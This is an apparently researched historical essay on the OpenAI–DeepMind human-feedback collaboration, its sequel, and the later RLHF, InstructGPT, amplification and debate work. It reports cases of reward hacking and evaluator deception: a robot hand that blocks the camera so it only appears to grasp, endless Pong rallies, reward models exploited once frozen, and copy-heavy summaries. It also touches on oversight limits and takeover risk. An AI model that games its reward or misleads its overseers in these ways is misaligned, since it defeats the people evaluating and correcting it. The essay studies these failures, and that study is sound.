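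Both announcements use the word "superhuman", but the paper does not. OpenAI claimed strong and sometimes superhuman performance in many of the environments it tested, and DeepMind claimed superhuman results in Enduro. Christiano and colleagues compared their agents with ordinary RL and gave no scores for human players, so readers cannot check either claim from the paper. The claims may well be true, since RL agents trained on the game score had already beaten people at some Atari games. If so, much of the credit belongs to RL rather than human feedback.

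DeepMind described Enduro as a game that is very difficult for traditional RL, but left out the paper's caveat that DQN did about as well by learning from the score. The omission is odd, since DeepMind developed DQN and Legg had co-written the best-known DQN paper.

OpenAI overstated a different explanation when it wrote that human feedback sometimes beats the normal reward "because the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward". That explanation fits Enduro better than the robot Ant, where the contractors were following the researchers' instructions. It also cannot fully explain the results, because synthetic feedback, which involved no human, slightly outperformed the normal reward on the robot tasks too.

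### Fooling the judge and fooling the reward model

Each lab also showed an animation of the method going wrong. OpenAI chose the robot hand that blocked the camera's view and only seemed to grasp an object, and DeepMind chose the endless rally in Pong. The two failures have different causes and need different remedies, though both look like an agent earning reward without doing the task.

The method works only if people's answers about the clips match what they want, and the reward model's predictions match those answers. With the robot hand, the answers did not match what people wanted. A single camera gives little sense of depth, so a hand in front of an object can appear to be grasping it. The people judging the clips preferred those that looked like grasping. The reward model learned that preference correctly, and the policy learned to make the hand look like it was grasping the object.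 Placing the hand between the camera and the object is presumably also easier to learn than grasping it.

In Pong, the reward model made wrong predictions even though the feedback it was trained on was correct. All of that feedback came from the start of training, so the model had to extrapolate to the rallies that came later. DeepMind described this as what happens if human feedback stops early, although the rallies reported in the paper came from a test with synthetic feedback.

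More comparisons would help with the Pong agent but not with the robot. If people kept watching through the same camera, they would keep making the same mistake, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce it more closely. OpenAI instead added white lines so that people could see depth. This worked for one robot and one camera angle, once the researchers knew about the problem.

OpenAI's example therefore contradicts a claim in DeepMind's announcement. Leike and colleagues wrote that, because feedback continues through training, "a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviours", and they called this a crucial part of any safety system. The people judging the robot hand could not correct its behaviour because they had not spotted it. DeepMind's claim is true only of bad behaviour that looks bad in a clip of one or two seconds. OpenAI stated that the method can do no better than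 the judges' intuition about what good behaviour looks like.

Both labs described these failures in language that suggests intention. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", and DeepMind of an agent that had "decided" that rallying was better than winning or losing a point. The agents could have behaved this way without any idea of deceiving anyone. Training made certain movements more likely because they received a higher predicted reward. In OpenAI's example, the predicted reward was higher because people had approved of how the movements looked.

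The evidence for both failures is thin, though one case of each is enough to show that such failures are possible. The grasping robot is not in the paper, and OpenAI did not report how many comparisons the robot had received, who judged the clips or how often the failure occurred. The Pong rallies are in the paper, but their frequency is given only as "sometimes".

DeepMind was more open about the benchmark results, naming two games on which the system had failed, while OpenAI named none. DeepMind also said that people would have to review fewer clips before the method could be useful on real-world problems. But OpenAI disclosed the more serious weakness, which is that the people judging the clips can be mistaken. This is more serious because the method takes its goal from their judgment and has no other source to correct it.

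### What reporters asked, and who answered

Amodei did much of the talking to the press. He told The Register (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 13 June) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments. He thought the method could become useful where a reward is hard to quantify, such as in driving, organising events, writing and providing tech support. Of these examples, only driving appears in the labs' announcements or the paper, and only in a video game.

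The Register pointed out that harder tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails, would need more feedback and could therefore be expensive. Amodei suggested two ways to reduce the cost. One was semi-supervised learning, in which a system also learns from unlabelled examples. The other was to get more information from each answer, for instance by letting people use language or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

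Richer answers were attractive because each comparison conveyed little information. OpenAI had described the backflip as needing about 900 "bits" of feedback. In information theory, a choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so 900 choices hold at most about 113 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. (The "tie" button raises the limit somewhat.) A person could describe a backflip in far fewer than 900 answers if the agent could understand the description. DeepMind's idea of feedback in ordinary language had the same appeal.

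Leike answered questions by email for The Verge's *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety*, published on 14 June. He said that the system already scaled from simulated robots to more complex Atari games, "which suggests that the system will scale further", and that the next step was to test it in more varied 3D environments. The experiments only partly support this prediction. The method extended to Atari, but it needed almost eight times as many human comparisons there as on the robots and matched ordinary RL less often.

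The Verge also asked Markus Wulfmeier, a robotics researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the research, about the paper. He said that for some simple tasks a programmer could define the goal more quickly than a person could teach it. He still thought that making human supervision more effective was increasingly important, and called the paper "a small step in the right direction". His reservation is fair. For a task such as moving a robot to the right as fast as possible, writing a one-line formula is quicker than making 700 comparisons. The backflip doesn't contradict his point, because OpenAI presented it as a movement that is simple to judge but hard to specify.

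The Verge's article repeated DeepMind's confusion about non-experts. The reporter wrote that the instructor need not know anything about programming or AI, and used the backflip to show that the work takes time but not much skill. The article does not mention that the paper's authors were the instructors, and it leaves out both of the failures that the labs had chosen to show. The Register did quote OpenAI's warning about the evaluator's intuition, but left out the robot hand example that explains it.

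When Wired covered the work in July, it reported that no DeepMind researcher was available to talk. A DeepMind spokesperson sent written comments instead, so only OpenAI had a researcher speaking for the project in that article. DeepMind was not refusing to discuss the paper in general, since Leike had answered The Verge three weeks earlier.

AI Business' *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation* (16 June 2017) was not independent reporting. After an opening about the need for regulation, which the paper does not discuss, the article repeats almost word for word several sentences that The Register had published three days earlier.

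### Robot rebellions and mundane failures

Other outlets presented the paper as a defence against hostile machines. The website Inverse ran Patel's *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion* with a subheading saying that the robot apocalypse "won't be arriving just yet". TechRadar's *Teaching machines not to cheat* used the subheading "Less cheating, fewer Skynets", a reference to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Engadget opened its 7 July article with robots that might "exterminate or subjugate the entire human race".

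Engadget nevertheless explained reward hacking well, by comparing it to pushing everything on the floor into a closet and calling the room clean. It also said the method needed too much human time to be widely applicable. But it ended with the hope that such collaborations could stop machines from becoming smart enough to destroy everyone. The method changes what an agent is trained to pursue but doesn't limit how capable it becomes, and the researchers hoped it would work with more powerful agents.

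Neither announcement mentions extinction, rebellion or superintelligence. The headlines were probably due in part to Musk, who was famous for his warnings about AI. The Verge, Inverse, TechRadar and Engadget all brought up his connection with OpenAI, although neither lab had mentioned him and there is no sign that he was involved in the research. But the connection to catastrophe was already in the paper. When Christiano and colleagues mention concern about misalignment, the works they cite include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI might threaten humanity. The Verge opened with Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything on Earth into them.

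Amodei made a different case for the work in his interview with Wired, which Axios summarized and quoted. He said people worried about bad outcomes should study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today". He thought this "less scary and a lot saner" than talking about a problem that might arrive in 50 years.

This argument is about method, and it holds even if the distant problem is real. OpenAI itself had mentioned long-term safety in its announcement. Researchers can reproduce a boat that circles for points or a hand that blocks the camera and then test a remedy, which they cannot do with a machine that nobody has built. The argument does depend on today's failures resembling later ones, and headline writers obscured that question by going straight from Atari games to the end of the world. Metz (2017) stayed closer to Amodei's approach in *Teaching A.I. Systems to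 Behave Themselves*, an August *New York Times* article that used OpenAI's CoastRunners agent to explain how rewards work.

By the end of the year, other stories about dangerous AI were mentioning the collaboration as background. On 12 December, Fortune covered new DeepMind safety tests in small grid-based games, under a headline about whether AI could "Break Free and Kill Us All". It used OpenAI's description of the joint project as an algorithm that works out what humans want "by being told which of two proposed behaviors is better".

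By then, OpenAI's researchers had also published some alarming language under their names. In October, Sutskever and Amodei (2017) wrote about the lab's work for the *Wall Street Journal* in *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat*. They opened with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which had beaten a semi-professional player on 8 July and the world's top solo player about a month later. A caption then presented the training method designed with DeepMind as an answer to how to create AI "that doesn't pose a threat to humanity".

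Newspaper editors usually write the headlines and captions, so the strongest wording may not be the authors'. But the choice of opening suggests how OpenAI's leaders now saw the two projects. In June, Sutskever had told Musk about Dota 2 and left out the work with DeepMind. Four months later, an article under his name used Dota 2 to show how quickly AI was improving and the work with DeepMind to show what could be done about it.

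## How long did the joint work last, and where did the authors go?

The collaboration produced one sequel, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Ibarz and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in Montreal in December 2018, eighteen months after the first paper appeared. In 2017 OpenAI had said the labs planned to keep working together, and Leike had told Wiblin and Harris that follow-up work was under way.

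This time most of the authors worked at DeepMind: Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg. Geoffrey Irving and Amodei worked at OpenAI. Christiano, Brown and Martic were not authors, though the authors thank Martic for his feedback.

### What demonstrations added

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that starts by acting at random reaches few interesting situations, so a person comparing its clips can teach it little. Comparisons also provide little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. Recordings of a person playing well help with both problems, because they show the agent parts of the game it might never find and contain many choices per minute. But an agent that only copies a person cannot play much better than that person, so the researchers used recordings for the agent's initial training and comparisons to improve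 its play.

An expert game tester had recorded the demonstrations for an earlier project, playing three to nine episodes of each game. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations for each game last between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Qbert). A person would need about nine hours to make the largest set of comparisons, 6,800 for each game, at the paper's rate of 750 an hour.

The agent used a version of DQN that learns from demonstrations. It first trained only on the recordings, and this training pushed the estimated value of each action the tester had chosen at least 1 above that of every alternative. The agent then played, an annotator judged 500 pairs of clips from its play, and the reward model was first trained on those judgments. Next, the agent trained on the recordings again, because part of the algorithm uses the reward at each recorded step, and no useful reward model had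 existed earlier to supply it. After that, the agent played 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, with new comparisons and updates to the reward model along the way.

Ibarz and colleagues used the current reward model to score each old step whenever DQN drew it from its memory of past play, rather than storing rewards that would have gone out of date.

They also dropped two parts of the 2017 design: the set of three reward models and the rule of asking people to compare pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. That rule had done no better than picking pairs at random, and it slowed the updates. In some runs they added labels without asking anyone, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better.

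Most of the comparisons were synthetic. In some runs, contractors judged clips in batches about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. A full run at that pace takes about ten days, which is probably one reason so few runs used contractors.

### Results game by game

The researchers kept six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. The table gives average scores for the tester and for agents trained on demonstrations with either synthetic comparisons (including the free labels) or the real score.

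| Game | Tester | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

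Demonstrations helped most in the three new games and in Qbert. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, where human feedback had failed most clearly in 2017, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

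The demonstrations did not help in every game. In Enduro the tester drove rather badly, so copying the tester held the agent back. In Private Eye imitation was so hard to beat that comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the program added the free labels. The combined method beat imitation in seven of nine games according to the paper's abstract, but in all except Private Eye according to its results section.

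Seaquest was the worst result. The player's submarine has to surface, and the agent never learned to do it. The researchers had again hidden the end of each game and substituted a small penalty, which mattered less to the agent than the extra time it could spend shooting underwater. A comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 also produces the same answer as one between 10 and 100, so the reward model could not easily learn how much more some achievements were worth than others. OpenAI had announced in 2017 that its agents learned to value oxygen in this game, but those agents used a different algorithm, and an agent can value oxygen without learning to surface in time.

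Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro. This is a lower standard than "superhuman" suggests, because they compared the agent with one human tester, who averaged −8 at Pong and never scored above 0. The agent also beat the tester's average in Breakout, but the researchers leave that game out of their claim, perhaps because its results varied widely from run to run.

The sequel also helps explain the first paper's best result for human feedback, in Enduro. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 in that game, while DQN scored between 1,400 and 1,600. This supports the view that the contractors had made up for the 2017 algorithm's poor exploration. DQN wasn't better in general, since it scored less than half as much as the 2017 algorithm in BeamRider.

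### When people tried to help

In the sequel, human comparisons beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, did about as well in most games, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. These results mostly count against OpenAI's 2017 suggestion that human feedback sometimes beat the game's own reward because people shape rewards better.

The contractors' well-meant feedback was part of the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself does not punish death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward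 pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

Plain mistakes also did some harm. The contractors gave the wrong answer 5 to 10 percent of the time, but the allowance for random answers, inherited from 2017, covers an error rate of only 5 percent. The errors had little effect in most games, but Montezuma's Revenge gives points so rarely that a few wrong answers can spoil the reward model.

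These findings come from single runs, as the human results did in 2017. The paper's conference reviewers noticed how much depended on the synthetic judge. One reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues, who gave the paper a weak accept, asked whether the program was only helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward, and whether people were bad at giving this kind of feedback. The reviewer also proposed an experiment, not included in the published paper, in which people would spend the same time recording more demonstrations instead of comparing clips. That test would have been useful because the method is meant for tasks with no score.

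### A finished reward model still had loopholes

The most important safety result came from freezing the reward model. For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This was never significantly easier than the original task, even though the new agent had a finished reward model from the beginning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its real score collapsed while its predicted reward climbed.

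The reward models were usually about right over 1,000 steps but less accurate over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gave credit just before the character picked up a key, an agent could earn reward repeatedly by walking up to the key and back.

In the 2017 Pong experiment, all the comparisons came from early, clumsy play, and the agent ended up in endless rallies. Here the reward model had the full set of comparisons, and one agent had already learned to play well with it. So a reward model that has trained one good agent may still fail with the next, which can behave in ways the first never tried.

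When feedback continued during training, the researchers saw temporary drops in the true score but no lasting reward hacking. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop was an effective way to prevent it in Atari games. I would be more cautious, because most of the feedback was synthetic. It came from a program that read the true score, so a loophole couldn't fool it the way OpenAI's grasping robot had fooled people.

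In 2017 Amodei suggested to The Register that a reward model could also learn from unlabelled examples, which would reduce the human feedback needed. In the sequel, Ibarz and colleagues tried a leading technique of this kind, but it hardly reduced the number of comparisons needed and made training less stable. They also found by accident that a small misalignment in how they blacked out the on-screen score, between the recordings and the agent's own screen, reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended on demonstrations.

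### No third paper

ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*, an index of his conference papers, shows no further paper with any of the OpenAI co-authors until 2022. By then Leike was at OpenAI, and he and Christiano were among the twenty co-authors on its paper about training language models to follow instructions. In between, he published with Legg and with academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The index covers one person and leaves out reports and preprints, so it could miss a joint project. But Leike was the DeepMind researcher who was most involved and had most wanted closer ties, so December 2018 is the best available date for the end of the joint papers.

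Neither lab announced an end to the joint work, and nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why it stopped. OpenAI announced its "capped-profit" company in March 2019 and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. The new company may have made a third joint paper less likely after March 2019. But the sequel was due at the conference in May 2018, and no other joint project is known to have begun in the ten months between that deadline and the company's announcement. The company does not explain that gap, unless the plans for it, which OpenAI's founders had been arguing about since 2017, were affecting research before they became public.

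By the end of 2021, all four OpenAI researchers on the two papers (Christiano, Brown, Irving and Amodei) had left the lab. Their departures are a better-documented change, but they came too late to fully explain the gap in 2019.

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving led OpenAI's Reflection Team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) puts his time at OpenAI at two years, so he probably changed labs in 2019 or soon after. Two of the people who had connected the labs in 2018 had now swapped labs, and each could continue related research without a partner at the other. Beth Barnes, presumably the Elizabeth Barnes who proofread the Atari sequel, also went to OpenAI, where Irving hired her to run experiments on human debates.

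In February 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute named Irving its research director, and he later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination was important and short of resources. By 2026 he had co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies how to align AI systems more capable than people. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that he and Amodei, the sequel's two OpenAI authors, had disagreed about how far training by example would go. This was in 2018 or 2019, around the time they published the sequel. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would go on behaving well as researchers scaled it up. Irving doubted that anyone could count on this once a system passed human ability.

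### Where the six authors went

Three of the 2017 paper's six authors later worked at Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and DeepMind. Amodei became OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. He is its chief executive. Brown returned to OpenAI from Google Brain, was the first author of its 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, and then co-founded Anthropic.

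Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on alignment, and from 2023 he and Sutskever led a team on the alignment of superhuman systems. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over "core priorities" for quite some time, and that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He joined Anthropic later that month. His papers there include one from 2026 on blocking prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

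Christiano left OpenAI the year Leike arrived. He had led its alignment research and went on to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He still advises it, but recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The recusal is necessary because he now helps govern OpenAI. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit that controls the company appointed him to its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up within weeks of Leike's resignation. His main job is still at the Alignment Research Center, according to *One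 of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In the lectures published there, speaking for himself, he put the chance of AI systems taking control at roughly even if developers built them as fast and as easily as they could.

Legg is the only one of the six known to have stayed at the same lab throughout. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) describes him as Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and the leader of its technical AGI safety teams. In September 2026 he launched the DeepMind Institute to broaden public discussion of AGI. Asked that month about Amodei's call to slow the release of the most advanced models, he called it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

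Less is publicly known about Martic's later career than about his co-authors'. He was still on DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and co-wrote a paper with Legg and other DeepMind researchers in 2020, but his present role is unclear.

### Later safety work between competitors

Competing labs have worked together on safety since then, but less closely. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and each published its own findings. That July, in a paper called "Chain of Thought Monitorability", about forty researchers, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to preserve their ability to read the reasoning that models write out before answering. Legg and Irving were both among them. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at two labs had gone further, designing one algorithm,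 running the experiments together and jointly publishing the results, including the failures. That was easier when they were training an agent to play Pong than it would have been in 2025, when developing a training method together would have meant giving each other access to the models their companies sell.

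## How did the work shape OpenAI's safety team?

OpenAI's safety researchers kept working on human feedback after the joint papers. They moved the 2017 method from Atari games to text, and by 2022 the lab was using a version of it on models it offered to customers. In 2018 they also began publishing on the harder problem of how people can judge work they cannot check unaided.

### From games to text

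All three OpenAI researchers on the 2017 paper helped apply the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had already built. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of writing, and it writes by predicting one token after another. The version they used had 774 million parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts.

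In the simplest experiments, the model continued a passage from a book by 24 tokens. Contractors saw four continuations and chose the happiest or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. The reward model gave each whole continuation a single number, *r*, and predicted that a person would choose continuation *b* with probability

*P*(*b*) = exp(*r*_b) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃) + exp(*r*₄)).

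With two options, this is the formula from 2017. Offering four saved time, because the person had to read the passage only once.

The main addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The policy trained on

*R* = *r* − β ln(π / ρ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, the value the researchers used for news summaries, and training has made some summary 1,000 times as likely as it was before. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the original model's texts had a standard deviation of 1, so the summary has to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher to make up for the penalty.

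Without the penalty, the policy learned to write gibberish that scored well. When the reward was an automatic measure of cheerfulness, it wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". A policy trained with the penalty and 5,000 human choices wrote normal prose, and contractors preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Collecting 20,000 choices did not clearly improve the results.

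In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals together kept the text fluent. Contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

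The accident casts doubt on DeepMind's claim in 2017 that a person who gives feedback throughout training can spot and correct undesired behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any contractor stop the training could have prevented the accident, which implies that contractors could have noticed the problem. But low ratings could not correct the behaviour while the sign of the reward was wrong, because a more accurate reward model would only have made the policy better at producing text that people disliked.

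For the summarisation experiments, the researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two sets of documents, Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Contractors preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. These lopsided results made the researchers suspicious, and they found that the models were mostly copying whole sentences from the source. A simple program that copied the first three sentences did even better with the contractors.

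Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But the researchers had wanted summaries that were good as well as accurate. They suspected that some contractors were looking mainly for copied text because it was quick to check. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time, while a researcher and a contractor agreed less than half the time.

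### Summaries, collected in batches

Like the 2017 team, Ziegler and colleagues collected human judgments during training and asked for most of them early, with three-quarters of those made after the start due by the halfway point. They blamed the poor quality of the data partly on collecting it during training. A bug in any component could stop the whole system, and the reward model might train on a contractor's poor work before anyone noticed the problem. They recommended collecting judgments in batches instead.

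Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed that advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sent contractors a large batch of paired summaries of Reddit posts, retrained the models on all the data collected so far, and repeated the process. They also trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. When choosing between two summaries, contractors now agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent).

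The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the Reddit users 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for this, people still preferred the summaries of the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 percent of the time.

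The experiment could not show that comparisons were the best use of people's time. Collecting them took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test the alternative of having contractors spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate. One reviewer of the 2018 Atari sequel had asked for much the same test. Training the larger model with RL also took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor, compared with about one day for an Atari run in 2017.

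The researchers also measured how far they could optimize a policy against a learned reward before the reward stopped being useful. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asked people to rate the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, people tended to like the summaries less when the reward model scored them higher. The frozen reward models in the Atari sequel had failed in a similar way, although the researchers there measured the failure by the game's score rather than by human ratings.

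### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and, like GPT-2, was trained to predict text. When given an instruction, it might write more instructions instead of following the one it was given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented a three-step method to correct this and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

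About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model had about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons to learn from. The language model then trained on the reward model's scores, with the same kind of drift penalty as before.

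The researchers had to put all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step. When they shuffled them with pairs from other rankings, the reward model trained on each answer several times, in a different pair each time, and began to memorise the answers.

Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The comparison measured how well each model did what customers asked, not its knowledge, and it did not separate the effect of the written answers from that of the rankings. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of the task. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

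InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a given text (21 percent of the time versus 41 percent). It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more when prompted to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

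As in the Atari experiments, the instructions given to contractors had side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, so the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

### What survived from 2017

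The basic arrangement of human comparisons, reward model and RL lasted, but much of the rest changed, as the table shows.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | Four whole texts | Two whole summaries | Four to nine whole answers |
| Largest set of judgments | 5,500 comparisons | 60,000 choices | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
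| When they judged | Throughout training | Throughout training or all at the start | In batches | Mostly before RL |
| Policy's starting point | Untrained network | GPT-2 | GPT-3-style model trained on human summaries | GPT-3 trained on contractors' answers |
| Penalty for drifting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2017, the two clips in a pair almost never began from the same position. Comparing whole answers removed this difficulty, because both answers start from the same request. A whole answer also gets a single reward at the end, so the reward model no longer has to infer which moment a person liked, and the RL algorithm has to learn which words helped.

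Christiano and colleagues had concluded from the endless rallies in Pong that feedback must continue during training, yet most of the rankings for InstructGPT were of answers written before RL began. The models' different starting points probably explain the change. Clips of an untrained Pong agent contain little information about good play, whereas GPT-3 could already write, and after imitating the contractors it gave answers much like those it would give later. The drift penalty then kept it close to the kind of text people had judged, so the researchers mostly prevented unfamiliar behaviour instead of showing it to people as they had in 2017.

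The formulas for text omitted several of the 2017 refinements, including the allowance for random answers and the averaging of three reward models, but still rescaled the rewards.

### Judging what people cannot check

OpenAI had warned in 2017 that the method could do no better than its human judges. Adding lines to the picture had let judges see that a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object, but there is no equally simple way to help people judge a long legal argument or a complicated program. In 2018 Christiano and Amodei helped write two proposals for such cases.

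The first was amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as building a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into easier questions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. If the result is better than the model could have produced alone, the model trains to give that answer by itself. The process then repeats with the improved model as the helper.

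To check a 500-page report for contradictions, for example, a person might ask the copies to list the claims in each chapter and compare the lists, so no one would have to hold the whole report in mind. The proposal depends on whether important questions can be split up without losing something visible only in the whole, and on whether small errors in the parts add up. The experiments used algorithmic environments, so both questions remain open for judgments that people find hard.

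*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes a different approach, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge and each is trained to win. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy. With the robot hand, an opponent could have pointed out the gap between the fingers and the object and asked for a side view, and the judge would only have had to decide whether the gap was there.

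"AI Safety via Debate" supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly over an enormous amount of time. Real debaters are not perfect, and people do not check arguments reliably. The only experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The paper presented debate in ordinary language only as a proposal, and warned that the training could be unsafe even if its end result were aligned.

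The theory could also require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. By then all three worked at Google DeepMind, so one of the OpenAI team's main ideas had moved to the other lab with Irving.

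OpenAI kept working on the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that human feedback trains a system to avoid the mistakes people would find, but the aim is for it to avoid all mistakes. He described a simple way to help a person judge a large program, in which a second model points out possible bugs and the person checks each one. Checking bugs is much easier than finding them. Researchers can train the second model with ordinary human feedback because people can judge its work.

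### The team after 2017

The safety team's work on human feedback later passed to Irving's group, the Reflection team, which Christiano led by September 2020, according to Stiennon and colleagues. Author counts give a rough idea of how the work grew. The 2019 paper on text had eight authors, the 2020 paper on summaries had nine and the InstructGPT paper had twenty. These counts don't measure the team's size, since some authors may come from other groups.

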